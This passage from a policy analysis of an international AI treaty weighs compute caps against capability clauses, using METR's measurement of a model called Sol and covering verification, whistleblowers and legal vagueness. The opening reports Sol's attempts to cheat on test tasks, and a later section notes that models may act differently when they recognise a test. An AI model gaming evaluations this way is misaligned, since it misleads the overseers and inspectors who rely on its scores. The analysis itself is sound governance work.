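| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Estimate is legal, but the interval reaches the limit |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Estimate is illegal, but the interval includes legal values |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Illegal |

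METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

The burden of proof would probably decide such a case. An accuser who had to show with 95% confidence that Sol exceeded 40 hours would fail both under METR's usual method and with the cheating excluded. If OpenAI had to show that Sol was below the limit, it would fail with the cheating excluded, and the result under the usual method would be borderline.

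Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when testers want to know whether a model can do the work. But it also gives a low score to a model that is very good at breaking into test software, and a developer subject to a ban might welcome that score. Testers should repair the faulty tasks, rerun them, and measure the ability to break into software separately. They should also settle the instructions in advance, because METR believes a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats.

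METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI. Experts can evidently make a useful judgement without a single reliable number, so a treaty could let a panel weigh several kinds of evidence. However, OpenAI supplied those test results and had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR warns that the public should not rely on the arrangement as formal oversight. Treaty inspectors would need the right to report to other governments without asking the developer first.

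### Other choices that change the result

The measurement is imprecise even without much cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours and that a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy".

A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR attributes most of the movement to the new tasks and to random variation. A similar revision could move a model from a legal 30 hours to an illegal 46. An equivalent-capability clause avoids part of this problem if testers also run the reference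 models on the new tasks. Some of the problem would remain, because a revision can raise some models' horizons and lower others', as the January one did.

Test software can have an even larger effect on scores. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to Sol, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model as it works.

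Both results are useful. The standard software allows a fair comparison between models, while the higher score is a better guide to danger because a developer would use whatever software worked best. In an equivalence test, the reference model should also run on the software that works best for it, but nobody may be improving the software for an old model. If somebody does, the old model's score rises, and a clause that permits anything no better than the old model becomes looser. A drafter could prevent this by fixing the reference scores as of a particular date.

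An annex should also specify whether a model may write out its reasoning before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so this figure is not directly comparable with METR's horizons for models that can reason in writing, but parties could have a very large dispute if the annex left this condition open. The researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach about 30 minutes without written reasoning by the end of the decade, and Astra seems to have done so several years early. Their mistake is a reason to be wary of any clause that depends on what a developer could "reasonably expect" before training.

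### Where the newest results leave a 40-hour limit

METR's most recent update appeared on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

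If that is right, the leading models are very close to the hypothetical 40-hour limit, where a small error changes the verdict. The errors so far have been large. The interval for Sol, 5 to 40 hours, covers a factor of eight, or three doublings, which is almost eleven months of progress at the reported rate. A test that imprecise might not distinguish a model from its successor a year later.

The update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system might therefore exceed 40 hours on programming tasks but be unable to do a researcher's job for a week.

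Critics think METR's tasks differ widely from real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR's human comparison group is small and biased. METR acknowledges several differences from real work, including that its tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or agents. These criticisms are good reasons not to treat 40 hours on METR's tasks as 40 hours of any employee's work.

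A drafter could avoid the argument by defining the breach as the score itself, whatever it implies about real work. Developers would then know exactly which score they had to stay below. But the score would be another proxy, like compute, and a developer could build a dangerous system that happened to do badly on the chosen tasks. A test score is probably a closer proxy than compute because it measures something the system does.

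### Why a low score proves little

A test shows only what a system did under particular conditions, and the system may be capable of more. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. A high score without cheating is therefore good evidence that a system has an ability, while a low score is only weak evidence that it doesn't. In their notes on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues expect that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better. Clearance from a test should expire after a fixed period, or when somebody discovers such a method.

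The treaty could also include a rule for uncertain results. For example:

> A system exceeds the limit if the whole of the 95% confidence interval lies above it. If only part of the interval reaches or exceeds the limit, the developer shall suspend use of the system until further tests resolve the doubt.

Under this rule, Sol would go to further testing whether testers used METR's usual method or left out the cheating attempts. A developer would gain little from making the result noisy, because noise would lead to suspension. However, the rule would also suspend some harmless systems. Opus 4.6 would be suspended too, although Transformer puts its estimated horizon at about Sol's 11.3 hours. The parties might let developers keep existing models in use and apply the rule only to new ones.

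Testing a model can still require the developer's cooperation even when everyone knows the model exists, unless its trained parameters have been published and anyone can run tests on them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba that METR did without the developers' involvement, whereas METR worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on its recent evaluations of their models. A treaty would have to replace this voluntary cooperation with a duty to provide the model, its usual software and its written reasoning, all of which METR had for Sol.

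Inspectors might learn more by working inside a company. METR did so at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff, data on training and compute, and results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

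The review partly supports the case for a backstop. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. An inspector who looked only at compute would therefore have missed the cause. Tests of Anthropic's public products would also have missed three unreleased models that the company completed between July and October. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful from the published report, to keep it from competitors. Governments that could not see this evidence would have to trust the inspector's judgement, and rival governments might refuse to.

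### Finding a project that nobody has declared

With a compute cap, inspectors at least know what to look for. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and its cap of 10^24 FLOP, and how hard Scher and colleagues think each cluster would be to find. Their times for sixteen H100 chips assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their maximum speed. The times for larger clusters are extrapolated from theirs, assuming that speed grows in proportion to the number of chips.

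| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 17 weeks | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably relatively easy |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the compute cap in less than two weeks, so enforcing even the cap would require a difficult search. But a laboratory with fewer than a hundred chips would need months. During that time, somebody might notice the chips, a supplier might report an order, or an employee might disclose the work.

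A capability or purpose clause removes this lower limit on what inspectors must look for. A developer who had found a much better algorithm might need only one H100, which cost about $31,000 in 2025 and could reach 10^22 FLOP in four months. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk about an earlier version of the MIRI proposal, compares one H100's power use to that of an average home. A data centre with 50,000 chips therefore uses as much electricity as a town, but sixteen chips use as much as sixteen homes, which an intelligence agency is unlikely to notice.

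Published work on verification mostly concerns large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale development, ranging from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues cite that paper and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) to support their view that inspectors can check what the chips in a monitored data centre are doing.

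In his talk Scher describes three ways to do this, and emphasizes that the research is at an early stage:

- Chips could report on their own work, though a government that owned them might tamper with the reports.
- Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips, since training a large model requires them to exchange far more data than running one does.
- A developer could hand over details of what the chips had computed, and inspectors could repeat a small part to see whether the results match.

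Repeating part of the work would be the most useful of these methods for a backstop, because it could confirm that inspectors had received the real training code. They could use the code to judge the training method and perhaps the purpose, and then test the finished model. Slowing the connections between groups of chips would help less, because a project that fits on one small group barely needs them. Inspectors must know where the chips are before they can use any of the three methods.

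Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether somebody is training a new model than whether people are using an existing one safely. An equivalent-capability clause that counts tools and prompting would require the harder check, since a user could raise a model's ability without any training.

### Following people instead of chips

Scher and colleagues would also track AI researchers. They estimate that there are about 5,000 technical staff, starting from a count of 2,708 contributors to six well-known models and allowing for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little about their staff. They also quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's research laboratory for artificial general intelligence, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model with a giant computing budget.

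Governments could plausibly follow the careers of 5,000 people, but a backstop also has to cover a surprising discovery by somebody outside that group, such as a doctoral student whom no company has hired. The wider pool includes about 70,000 people who attend the main conferences, about a million who work for the most relevant hardware companies, and between several million and tens of millions who have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

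AI may make this approach less reliable. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to its use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers still directed most of the work. But if AI assistants let less experienced people do similar research, a list of known experts will become a poorer guide to who could break the treaty.

Article IX of the MIRI draft suggests that American and Chinese officials could check compliance with the draft's research limits by interviewing people who had worked on restricted topics, monitoring where they were employed, and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. As a precedent for monitoring employment, the draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Paying researchers to do other work may well cost less than monitoring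 them.

Interviews will work better against a private company than against a government. The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but if that state is running the secret project, few researchers will admit to it in front of one of its officials. Embedded auditors can see much more, including the internal targets that reveal what a team is trying to build, but somebody must first identify the organization as high-risk.

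Whistleblowers can reveal a project that no one else has identified. Article X would give them confidential and optionally anonymous reporting channels, protect them and their families from retaliation, cancel any contract that forbids them to report, and require governments to offer asylum. Scher and colleagues also consider financial rewards, but note that some governments might see these as paying people to betray their country.

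A small project has fewer potential whistleblowers, however. If each of n members independently has a probability q of reporting it, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each person on a project independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, a project of 100 people has an 87% chance of exposure, while a project of five has less than a 10% chance. In practice, people's decisions to report are not independent, and a small group of friends is probably even more secretive than this calculation implies.

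Insiders are also better at reporting breaches of purpose and anti-avoidance clauses than breaches of capability clauses. An employee may know from meetings that the real aim is to build a superintelligence, or that managers divided a training run to avoid inspection. The same employee may not know whether the model is as capable as one in a treaty annex, and would have to smuggle out test results or the model itself to prove that it is.

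Scher says in his talk that verifying a research ban "looks pretty hard" and calls it one of the plan's weak points. The later paper adds more detailed methods but still concedes that a small project on an unfamiliar kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. The draft's list of approved training methods gives inspectors some indirect help. If an unfamiliar algorithm appears in a declared run, they can infer that somebody may have done restricted research and ask where the algorithm came from. But a developer who stays below the reporting threshold doesn't have to declare its runs, so inspectors may never see the algorithm.

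### Why screening small projects produces false alarms

Suppose one country has 10,000 small AI projects, of which five break the treaty. Its inspectors screen the projects using staff records, chip purchases and training data. The screening flags 90% of the projects in breach and 5% of the innocent ones, which would be impressive given how little is known about verification.

On average, the method flags 4.5 real breaches and about 500 of the 9,995 innocent projects. Fewer than 1% of the flagged projects are in breach, even though the method seems accurate, because innocent projects are so much more common.

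The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory, although its Executive Council can change the limit. At that rate, inspectors would need about 25 years to visit every flagged project once. That is not much less than the 32 years international inspectors now take, on average, to return to an unscheduled chemical plant. If they chose the 20 projects at random, they would find a breach in fewer than one year in five.

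To reduce the total to 20 flagged projects a year without missing more breaches, the method could wrongly flag at most 0.16% of innocent projects, about one in 640. Evidence such as broad training data or a former OpenAI employee on the staff seems far too weak to achieve this, because both are common in legitimate work.

A second check would help more than a slightly better first one. Inspectors might ask each flagged project for its training records before requesting a visit. If this check were as accurate as the first and made its errors independently, it would leave about four real breaches and 25 false alarms. Twenty inspections could find two or three of those breaches. But the errors would probably overlap, because a medical project with unusually broad data might look suspicious both in the screening and in its records.

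In this invented example, if 500 of the 10,000 projects were in breach, nearly half of those flagged would actually be in breach. Screening works less well as violations become rarer, and governments would presumably hope that breaches of this treaty were very rare.

### Acting on intelligence instead

A defender of backstops can reply that nobody needs to screen every small project. Police enforce conspiracy laws without searching every home by waiting for a tip or some other reason for suspicion. A treaty could likewise give inspectors no routine powers below the reporting threshold but allow an inspection when a government has credible information about a particular project.

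The MIRI draft already works largely this way. The United States and China would each run their own verification efforts, with access to everything the technical body knows, and any party could request an inspection. If intelligence produced 20 credible tips a year and a quarter were correct, the limit would be enough to find five breaches. The clause would barely affect innocent projects that nobody had reported.

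Scher and colleagues cite nuclear precedents for using shared intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has benefited from satellite images and documents that governments supplied about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and it called for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons, so a justified request for inspection may not be enough to stop a violation.

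Nuclear programmes are also easier to observe. Enriching uranium requires special materials and large plants that may be visible to satellites, while a small AI project can occupy an ordinary office. Intelligence about such a project would have to come mainly from intercepted messages or insiders, and there might be none. The reply therefore makes a convincing case that the parties can have a backstop without inspecting every university, but a less convincing case that the backstop would protect them, because a clause that relies on tips covers only the small projects that somebody exposes.

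A backstop could still be worth having, because without one a government with reliable evidence of a dangerous project below the compute cap might have no legal ground to demand that it stop. The possibility of exposure may also deter some developers, particularly companies with many employees and a reputation to protect. It is less likely to deter a secret government project with a few trusted staff.

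The evidence must also survive until inspectors arrive. Under Article X, the host government must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for an inspection. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles as they leave. These precautions are well suited to chips, but someone could delete a trained model or copy it to another country over the internet without leaving the building. A better clause would add:

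> Once a Party learns of an inspection request, it shall ensure that nobody deletes, alters or transfers the AI systems at the site or the records of their training. If anyone does so without a satisfactory explanation, the Technical Body may presume that the missing material would have supported the request.

The presumption should be rebuttable because developers routinely delete old copies of their models to save space. Like a finding of avoidance, it should not by itself establish a forbidden aim. The clause would not cover files that a developer deleted before anyone requested an inspection, unless the treaty also required developers to keep their training records for a set period. A student with one chip might have to save a few files. A large laboratory would have to store far more, but it would already keep much of this for its own use.

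## Who decides, and what a vague clause costs

If a test puts a system's time horizon somewhere between 5 and 40 hours, someone with authority has to decide whether the system is legal, and developers have to guess that decision in advance. Legal scholars have studied the drawbacks of leaving a law's content to such later decisions, and most of their findings also apply to treaties.

### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

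Kaplow argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that a rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to work out its content in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because anyone who wants to obey it has to predict how a judge will read it, and the judge has to work out what it requires of past conduct. People are also more likely to comply with a rule they can easily look up than with a standard whose content a judge decides after they have acted.

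Lawmakers write a rule once, but a standard takes developers and judges extra work each time they apply it. A rule is therefore worth writing for situations that come up often, while rare ones can be left to a standard. A treaty can sensibly set a numerical threshold for ordinary training runs, of which there are thousands, and leave unusual projects to a general clause.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how precise a law is from when someone decides its content. A ban on "dangerous" training is vague when governments sign it, but if the technical body publishes detailed criteria before anyone starts training, developers face something close to a rule.

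David Weisbach, a tax scholar at the University of Chicago, explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why a system of rules may need a standard behind it. Drafters who rely on rules alone can't ignore rare transactions, because taxpayers look for the ones that are taxed too lightly and make them common. The drafters then add more rules, which complicates the code for everybody. With an anti-abuse standard in reserve, they can write simple rules for ordinary business and leave unusual transactions until somebody tries one.

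The argument is stronger for a compute cap than for a tax in one respect. A tax loophole does damage in proportion to its use, but Scher and colleagues fear even a single superintelligence, so a loophole in the cap could be disastrous even if only one developer found it.

Tax anti-abuse rules also tend to be available only to the government. It may argue that a company's purchase of its own shares was really a dividend, but a company that has paid a dividend can't normally claim later that it was really a share purchase. A treaty backstop should work the same way. A developer who wants to exceed the cap because its project is harmless should have to ask for an exception, not argue afterwards that the run was small in substance.

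This example uses invented figures to compare the staff time needed for specific rules and for a general clause. Suppose drafters can think of 50 ways to get round a cap. Negotiating a rule against each one takes 400 days, and applying such a rule to a case takes 5 days. A general clause takes 1,000 days to negotiate and 100 days to apply to each case. Each of the 50 schemes has a one-in-ten chance of coming up, and none comes up more than once, so there are five cases on average.

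- Fifty specific rules cost 20,000 days to write and 25 to apply.
- The general clause costs 1,000 days to write and 500 to apply.

Honest developers also have to find out whether the clause covers them. Before counting that work, the clause appears to take far less time than the alternative, but if 10,000 developers spend two days each on the question, that adds 20,000 days and the clause takes more. If a list of plainly safe activities spares nine in ten developers this work, the total for the clause falls to 3,500 days.

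The example leaves out the damage from a scheme that nobody foresaw, which none of the fifty rules would cover. For a treaty on superintelligence, that damage could matter more than all the staff time. But the example does suggest that the main burden of a vague clause may fall on people who have done nothing wrong, and that a drafter can reduce that burden a good deal.

### Decisions under the MIRI draft

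In Scher and colleagues' draft, a Director-General runs the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General and can recall them. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China. It can act only by consensus, and each member has a veto over the technical body.

| Decision | Who makes it | Time limit in the text | Can the United States or China block it? |
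|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a threshold or research boundary | Director-General | Immediate, for thirty days | Unclear at first; yes after thirty days |
| Reply to an accusation | The accused party | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to explain | No |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council | None for the vote | Yes |
| Finding of a violation | Executive Council | None | Yes |
| Protective Action, up to military force | Any party | None | No |
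| Review of a Protective Action | Executive Council | None | Yes |
| Amendment | Executive Council | None | Yes |

The Director-General may make an emergency change when inaction "poses a security risk", a standard that the Director-General also applies. The power covers compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that owners must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research. Article III doesn't specify whether the Director-General may reissue the same change on the thirty-first day. If so, a temporary change could become permanent without either government's approval. If not, the response to any danger that lasts longer than a month depends on both governments. Allowing one renewal would be a reasonable compromise.

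This flexibility would not automatically cover a new backstop. Article III lists the articles whose technical definitions the technical body may propose to change, and Article I is not among them. A drafter who adds an equivalent-capability clause also has to add its annexes to that list, or every new test might need a formal amendment.

Under Article XIV, the council circulates a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect once the council's members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. Japan, for example, could join a treaty with a narrow backstop and later find itself bound by a broad one. To withdraw, it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This amendment procedure makes revision quick, but it also gives smaller countries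 a good reason to insist on precise wording before they join.

### A veto over findings but not over force

Suppose the United States suspects a Chinese laboratory of building a forbidden system below the compute cap. China has five days to explain, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar request. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can ask the council for an inspection or a finding. Both need China's vote, and China must also approve the inspectors. China would face the same obstacle if it suspected an American company.

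MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" of disputes. The council could be neutral in a dispute between two other countries, but hardly when one of its own two members is accused. Adding members would not solve the problem, because each new member would also have a veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections, has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it within twelve hours. Copying this rule would remove the accused government's veto over inspections, and the MIRI draft's limit of 20 a year would still restrain requests made merely to annoy a rival.

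One argument for the veto is that the United States and China might refuse to sign without it. The draft also gives both governments everything the technical body learns, so a blocked finding does not leave the other side ignorant. But a blocked finding does more damage when the clause is vague. A government with evidence of a run above 10^24 FLOP can show other countries the figure, while one that complains a system is "equivalent" to a forbidden one can show only that it and its rival disagree about what the word means.

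Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence may act without a vote, including by force, against activities "aimed at" developing or deploying ASI in violation of Article I or any of Articles IV to VIII. Article I bans activities that "materially advance" toward ASI, a phrase the draft never defines. A government could therefore claim a violation without citing a numerical threshold. It would still have to show that the activity was aimed at developing or deploying ASI, but if it had already decided that a project was advancing toward ASI, it might easily persuade itself that the project's managers intended this.

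An equivalent-capability clause should also have its own article, even though Article IV, which contains the compute cap, looks like the natural place for it. Violating Article IV's limits without authorization triggers a presumption that the developer is seeking ASI. If the clause were in Article IV, an honest misjudgement of a model's ability could establish both the violation and the aim that Article XII requires.

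Scher and colleagues call Protective Actions a last resort, to follow sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Their safeguards also require any action to be necessary and proportionate, to minimize harm to civilians, and not to become a pretext for seizing territory or changing a regime. The acting government must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews the action later and can respond to abuse, for example by calling for sanctions.

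They also point out that governments already act this way, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. They think an explicit article deters violations better and lets the treaty limit how states use force. This is their most persuasive argument, because omitting Article XII would not stop a frightened government from attacking.

The safeguards are weaker than they look. A government may skip the gentler measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a government that fears superintelligence will probably consider most situations urgent. Since the later review needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack. Under Article XII, other parties should also not retaliate against measured actions or treat them as aggression, which gives an attacker legal protection it would otherwise lack. A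 drafter could at least exclude the phrase "materially advance", and any backstop, from the grounds for force. Governments would then have to rely on sanctions against a small project unless they could prove it was seeking ASI.

### What a researcher can know in advance

Article IX requires each government to penalize researchers who do restricted work. Scher and colleagues expect the penalties may need to be severe. They cite the fines and imprisonment in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as precedent, and suggest that governments might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek ASI. A researcher who may go to prison needs more certainty about what is restricted than a government that may receive a diplomatic complaint for breaching the treaty.

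Criminal law generally requires fair notice, meaning that people must be able to find out what is forbidden before they do it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids punishing anyone for an act that was not a crime at the time. The European Court of Human Rights requires that people can tell what would make them guilty from a law's wording, with help from court decisions or a lawyer if necessary. American courts strike down criminal laws so vague that ordinary people have to guess at their meaning. In *Bond* the Supreme Court avoided striking down the chemical-weapons law by reading it narrowly, but judges can't always save a statute that way.

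In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a catch-all clause as too vague. The clause was part of a federal law that lengthened sentences for people who illegally possessed a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offenses. The law's definition of a violent felony listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any other crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The Court had interpreted those words in four earlier cases without finding a workable test.

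In *Johnson*, the Court objected to making judges estimate the risk in an imaginary typical case of each crime. It saw no general problem with applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. An equivalent-capability clause with a named reference model and published tests would therefore have a fair chance in an American court. A crime of "materially advancing toward ASI" would be harder to defend, since a judge would have to estimate the distance to something nobody has built. Requiring prosecutors to prove that the researcher acted deliberately would make it easier to defend.

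If the Director-General lowers a threshold in an emergency on Tuesday, a government can order a developer to stop that day, but it can't punish the developer for training it did on Monday. Some countries' constitutions may not let an international official change what counts as a crime at all. National laws should therefore separate the duty to stop, which can change overnight, from the criminal penalty, which should apply only after the person has received notice.

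Giving notice can also reveal a secret. If the technical body announces that an algorithm is illegal because it cuts the necessary compute a hundredfold, every laboratory learns which algorithm to try. Scher and colleagues mention a partial solution, the American Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the government can order an inventor not to disclose or use an invention. The government can then tell one person exactly what is forbidden without telling everyone else. The authorities can't send an order to a developer they haven't found, but they could still prosecute that developer for a precisely defined offence, such as hiding a run or making a false declaration.

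### Making the clause more predictable

The simplest remedy is to let people ask the technical body where restricted research begins. Article VIII already allows researchers, organizations and governments to do this, but it sets no deadline and does not say whether the answer binds anyone. An advance ruling would be more useful if it came within thirty days and protected the developer for as long as the facts matched the application. Developers with something to hide would not ask, and honest ones would lose up to a month waiting. If 5% of 10,000 small projects asked each year, the staff would have to answer about ten requests a week.

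A list of safe activities works faster because nobody has to apply. When critics called the US Treasury's anti-abuse regulation for partnerships vague and overbroad, Gunn (2001), in *The Use and Misuse of Antiabuse Rules*, defended such regulations partly because they offer useful guidance about what is not abusive. But a developer can design a dangerous project to fit the description of a safe one. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by permitting research on medicine, robotics and other applications only if the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". This makes its list much less helpful, because a researcher has to decide whether the work meets that vague condition before relying on the exemption. A better list would use facts that people can check, such as model size, compute and the kind of data.

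A rebuttable presumption keeps more of the coverage. Under American anti-abuse doctrines, courts traditionally weigh the facts of a case without considering the tax statute involved. Choi argues in *The substantive canons of tax law* that the results are inconsistent because some judges consider the statute anyway, and would turn the doctrines into presumptions that the statute's text or purpose can rebut. An AI treaty could similarly presume that a system is equivalent if it scores within 5% of a reference model, and let the developer show that the score is misleading. Developers would get a number to plan around, though some would aim to score just below the 5% margin. The presumption should not decide criminal trials, in which the prosecution normally has to prove guilt.

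An expert panel, like the one that British tax officials must consult, would take some weeks to give an opinion. The panel should become more useful as its opinions accumulate. *Corporate Shams*, an empirical study of American tax cases, argues that more than a century of court opinions together mark the point where legal planning becomes abuse. An AI panel would start with no earlier cases and would have to keep parts of its reasoning secret, so developers might wait years for comparable guidance.

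Governments can also require a review before any penalty. The review slows the response little if an order to halt comes first. Without such an order, the penalty could come too late, because a developer could finish training and copy the model before the review ended. The accused should be able to reply within days, not after six months as under the EU's designation procedure.

The riskiest remedy is to let the whole clause expire unless the parties renew it. Expiry makes governments review how the clause has worked, but under the MIRI draft's voting rules either council member could end the clause by doing nothing, and a developer could wait for it to expire. It makes more sense for individual orders to expire, since the technical body can issue a new one if the danger continues.

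Several of these remedies fit together in one provision:

> (1) The Technical Body may order a developer to halt work that it reasonably suspects of breaching this Article. The order takes effect at once and lapses after thirty days unless a panel of seven experts confirms it by majority. (2) A Party shall impose criminal penalties only on a person who knowingly disobeyed an order, made a false declaration or concealed a training run. (3) A breach of this Article does not by itself establish an aim of creating artificial superintelligence or permit Protective Actions.

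The majority vote helps only if neither council member can veto the order, so Article III would need an exception for it. The United States and China might each accept two seats on the panel if experts from other countries held the remaining three. Paragraph 2 would let some guilty people escape punishment for what they did before an order arrived, but the treaty's first aim is to stop the work.

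### Revising the number instead

The best alternative to a backstop is a cap that officials can lower quickly. Lowering it requires no debate about equivalence or motive, and everybody can read the new number. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General could lower the cap the day a better algorithm became known, whereas even a well-run dispute over equivalence would take weeks.

In other treaties, the speed of revision depends heavily on the procedure. The Novichok agents were added to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules more than two years after the attack in Salisbury. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls. The change normally binds every party six months later, with no new ratification. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries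 that ratify it. A similar procedure for AI would work well for lowering a compute threshold, but badly for covering a kind of system that the treaty doesn't measure in FLOP.

A lower cap also applies to developers who don't use the method that prompted it. Suppose one laboratory finds a method that needs a hundredth of the compute. To keep the same protection, the technical body would have to cut the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP and the reporting threshold from 10^22 to 10^20, which a single H100 can reach in a little over a day. Many students and small companies would have to report their work because of a method they had never heard of. The technical body could instead impose the lower limit only on runs that use the method, but it would then have to describe the method publicly.

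The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques handles this better, because it bans new methods without having to name them. But the list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP, and extending it to smaller ones would require many more inspections.

If the two council members disagree, revising the threshold can leave a dangerous run legal, while a backstop can leave its legality in dispute between two nuclear powers. Under revision, the old threshold returns thirty days after an emergency cut if either member refuses to approve the cut. A developer could then complete an unreported run of almost 10^22 FLOP, and the run would be lawful unless somebody could prove that it was seeking ASI. Under a backstop, the same run might still be illegal, but the council could not agree to say so, and each government would act on its own reading. One way to reduce the problem with revision is to keep an emergency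 cut in force for a year unless both governments vote to lift it, though a mistaken cut could then burden a great many people for that year.

Quick revision, combined with an express power to suspend finished systems, would provide much of the protection of an equivalent-capability clause with less uncertainty.

Even quick revision of the cap would fail if a laboratory kept its method secret. Under a numerical limit, a developer who stays below the cap has no duty to disclose a discovery, while a backstop can place that duty on the one person who knows about it. A narrower rule could achieve part of the same effect by requiring anyone who finds a tenfold saving in training compute to report it through the secure channels in Article IX. That rule would be easier to understand than a test of equivalence, but it would not cover a system that became dangerous for reasons other than efficiency.

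## Trying the clauses on hard cases

The three short clauses below are illustrations, not proposals. To make the basic ideas easier to compare, they leave out the exceptions, reporting duties and annexes that settle many disputes in advance in the wordings proposed so far. They back up the numerical limits in the MIRI draft, which caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs on an existing model at 10^23, and requires reports and approval from 10^22. Each clause would have its own article, so that a breach does not trigger the presumption that the developer is seeking superintelligence.

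> **Illustrative equivalent-capability clause.** No Party shall permit the development or use of an AI system as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP using the methods of 1 January 2026, regardless of the computation used to produce it. Systems in use on that date are exempt unless somebody makes them more capable.

> **Illustration: purpose.** No Party shall permit anyone to work on an AI system in order to give it greater general capability than the systems in use on 1 January 2026, whatever the method.

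> **Illustrative anti-avoidance clause.** If a main purpose of an arrangement is to keep training below a limit in Article IV, the Parties shall treat the arrangement as the training run it replaces.

The capability clause needs its second sentence because many existing models used more than 10^24 FLOP, and the MIRI draft lets people keep using them.

### Six cases

- **An efficient run.** A laboratory reports a run of 10^23 FLOP and gets approval. To everyone's surprise, the finished model performs as well as models that took ten times the computation.
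- **Twelve runs on an old model.** A company takes a powerful open model from 2025 and trains it further twelve times over three years, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. The model improves a great deal. The company says that each run met a new request from customers.
- **New software for an old model.** A developer leaves another powerful old model unchanged but builds much better software around it, which plans the work, supplies tools and checks the results. The developer advertises the product as the most capable general assistant ever sold.
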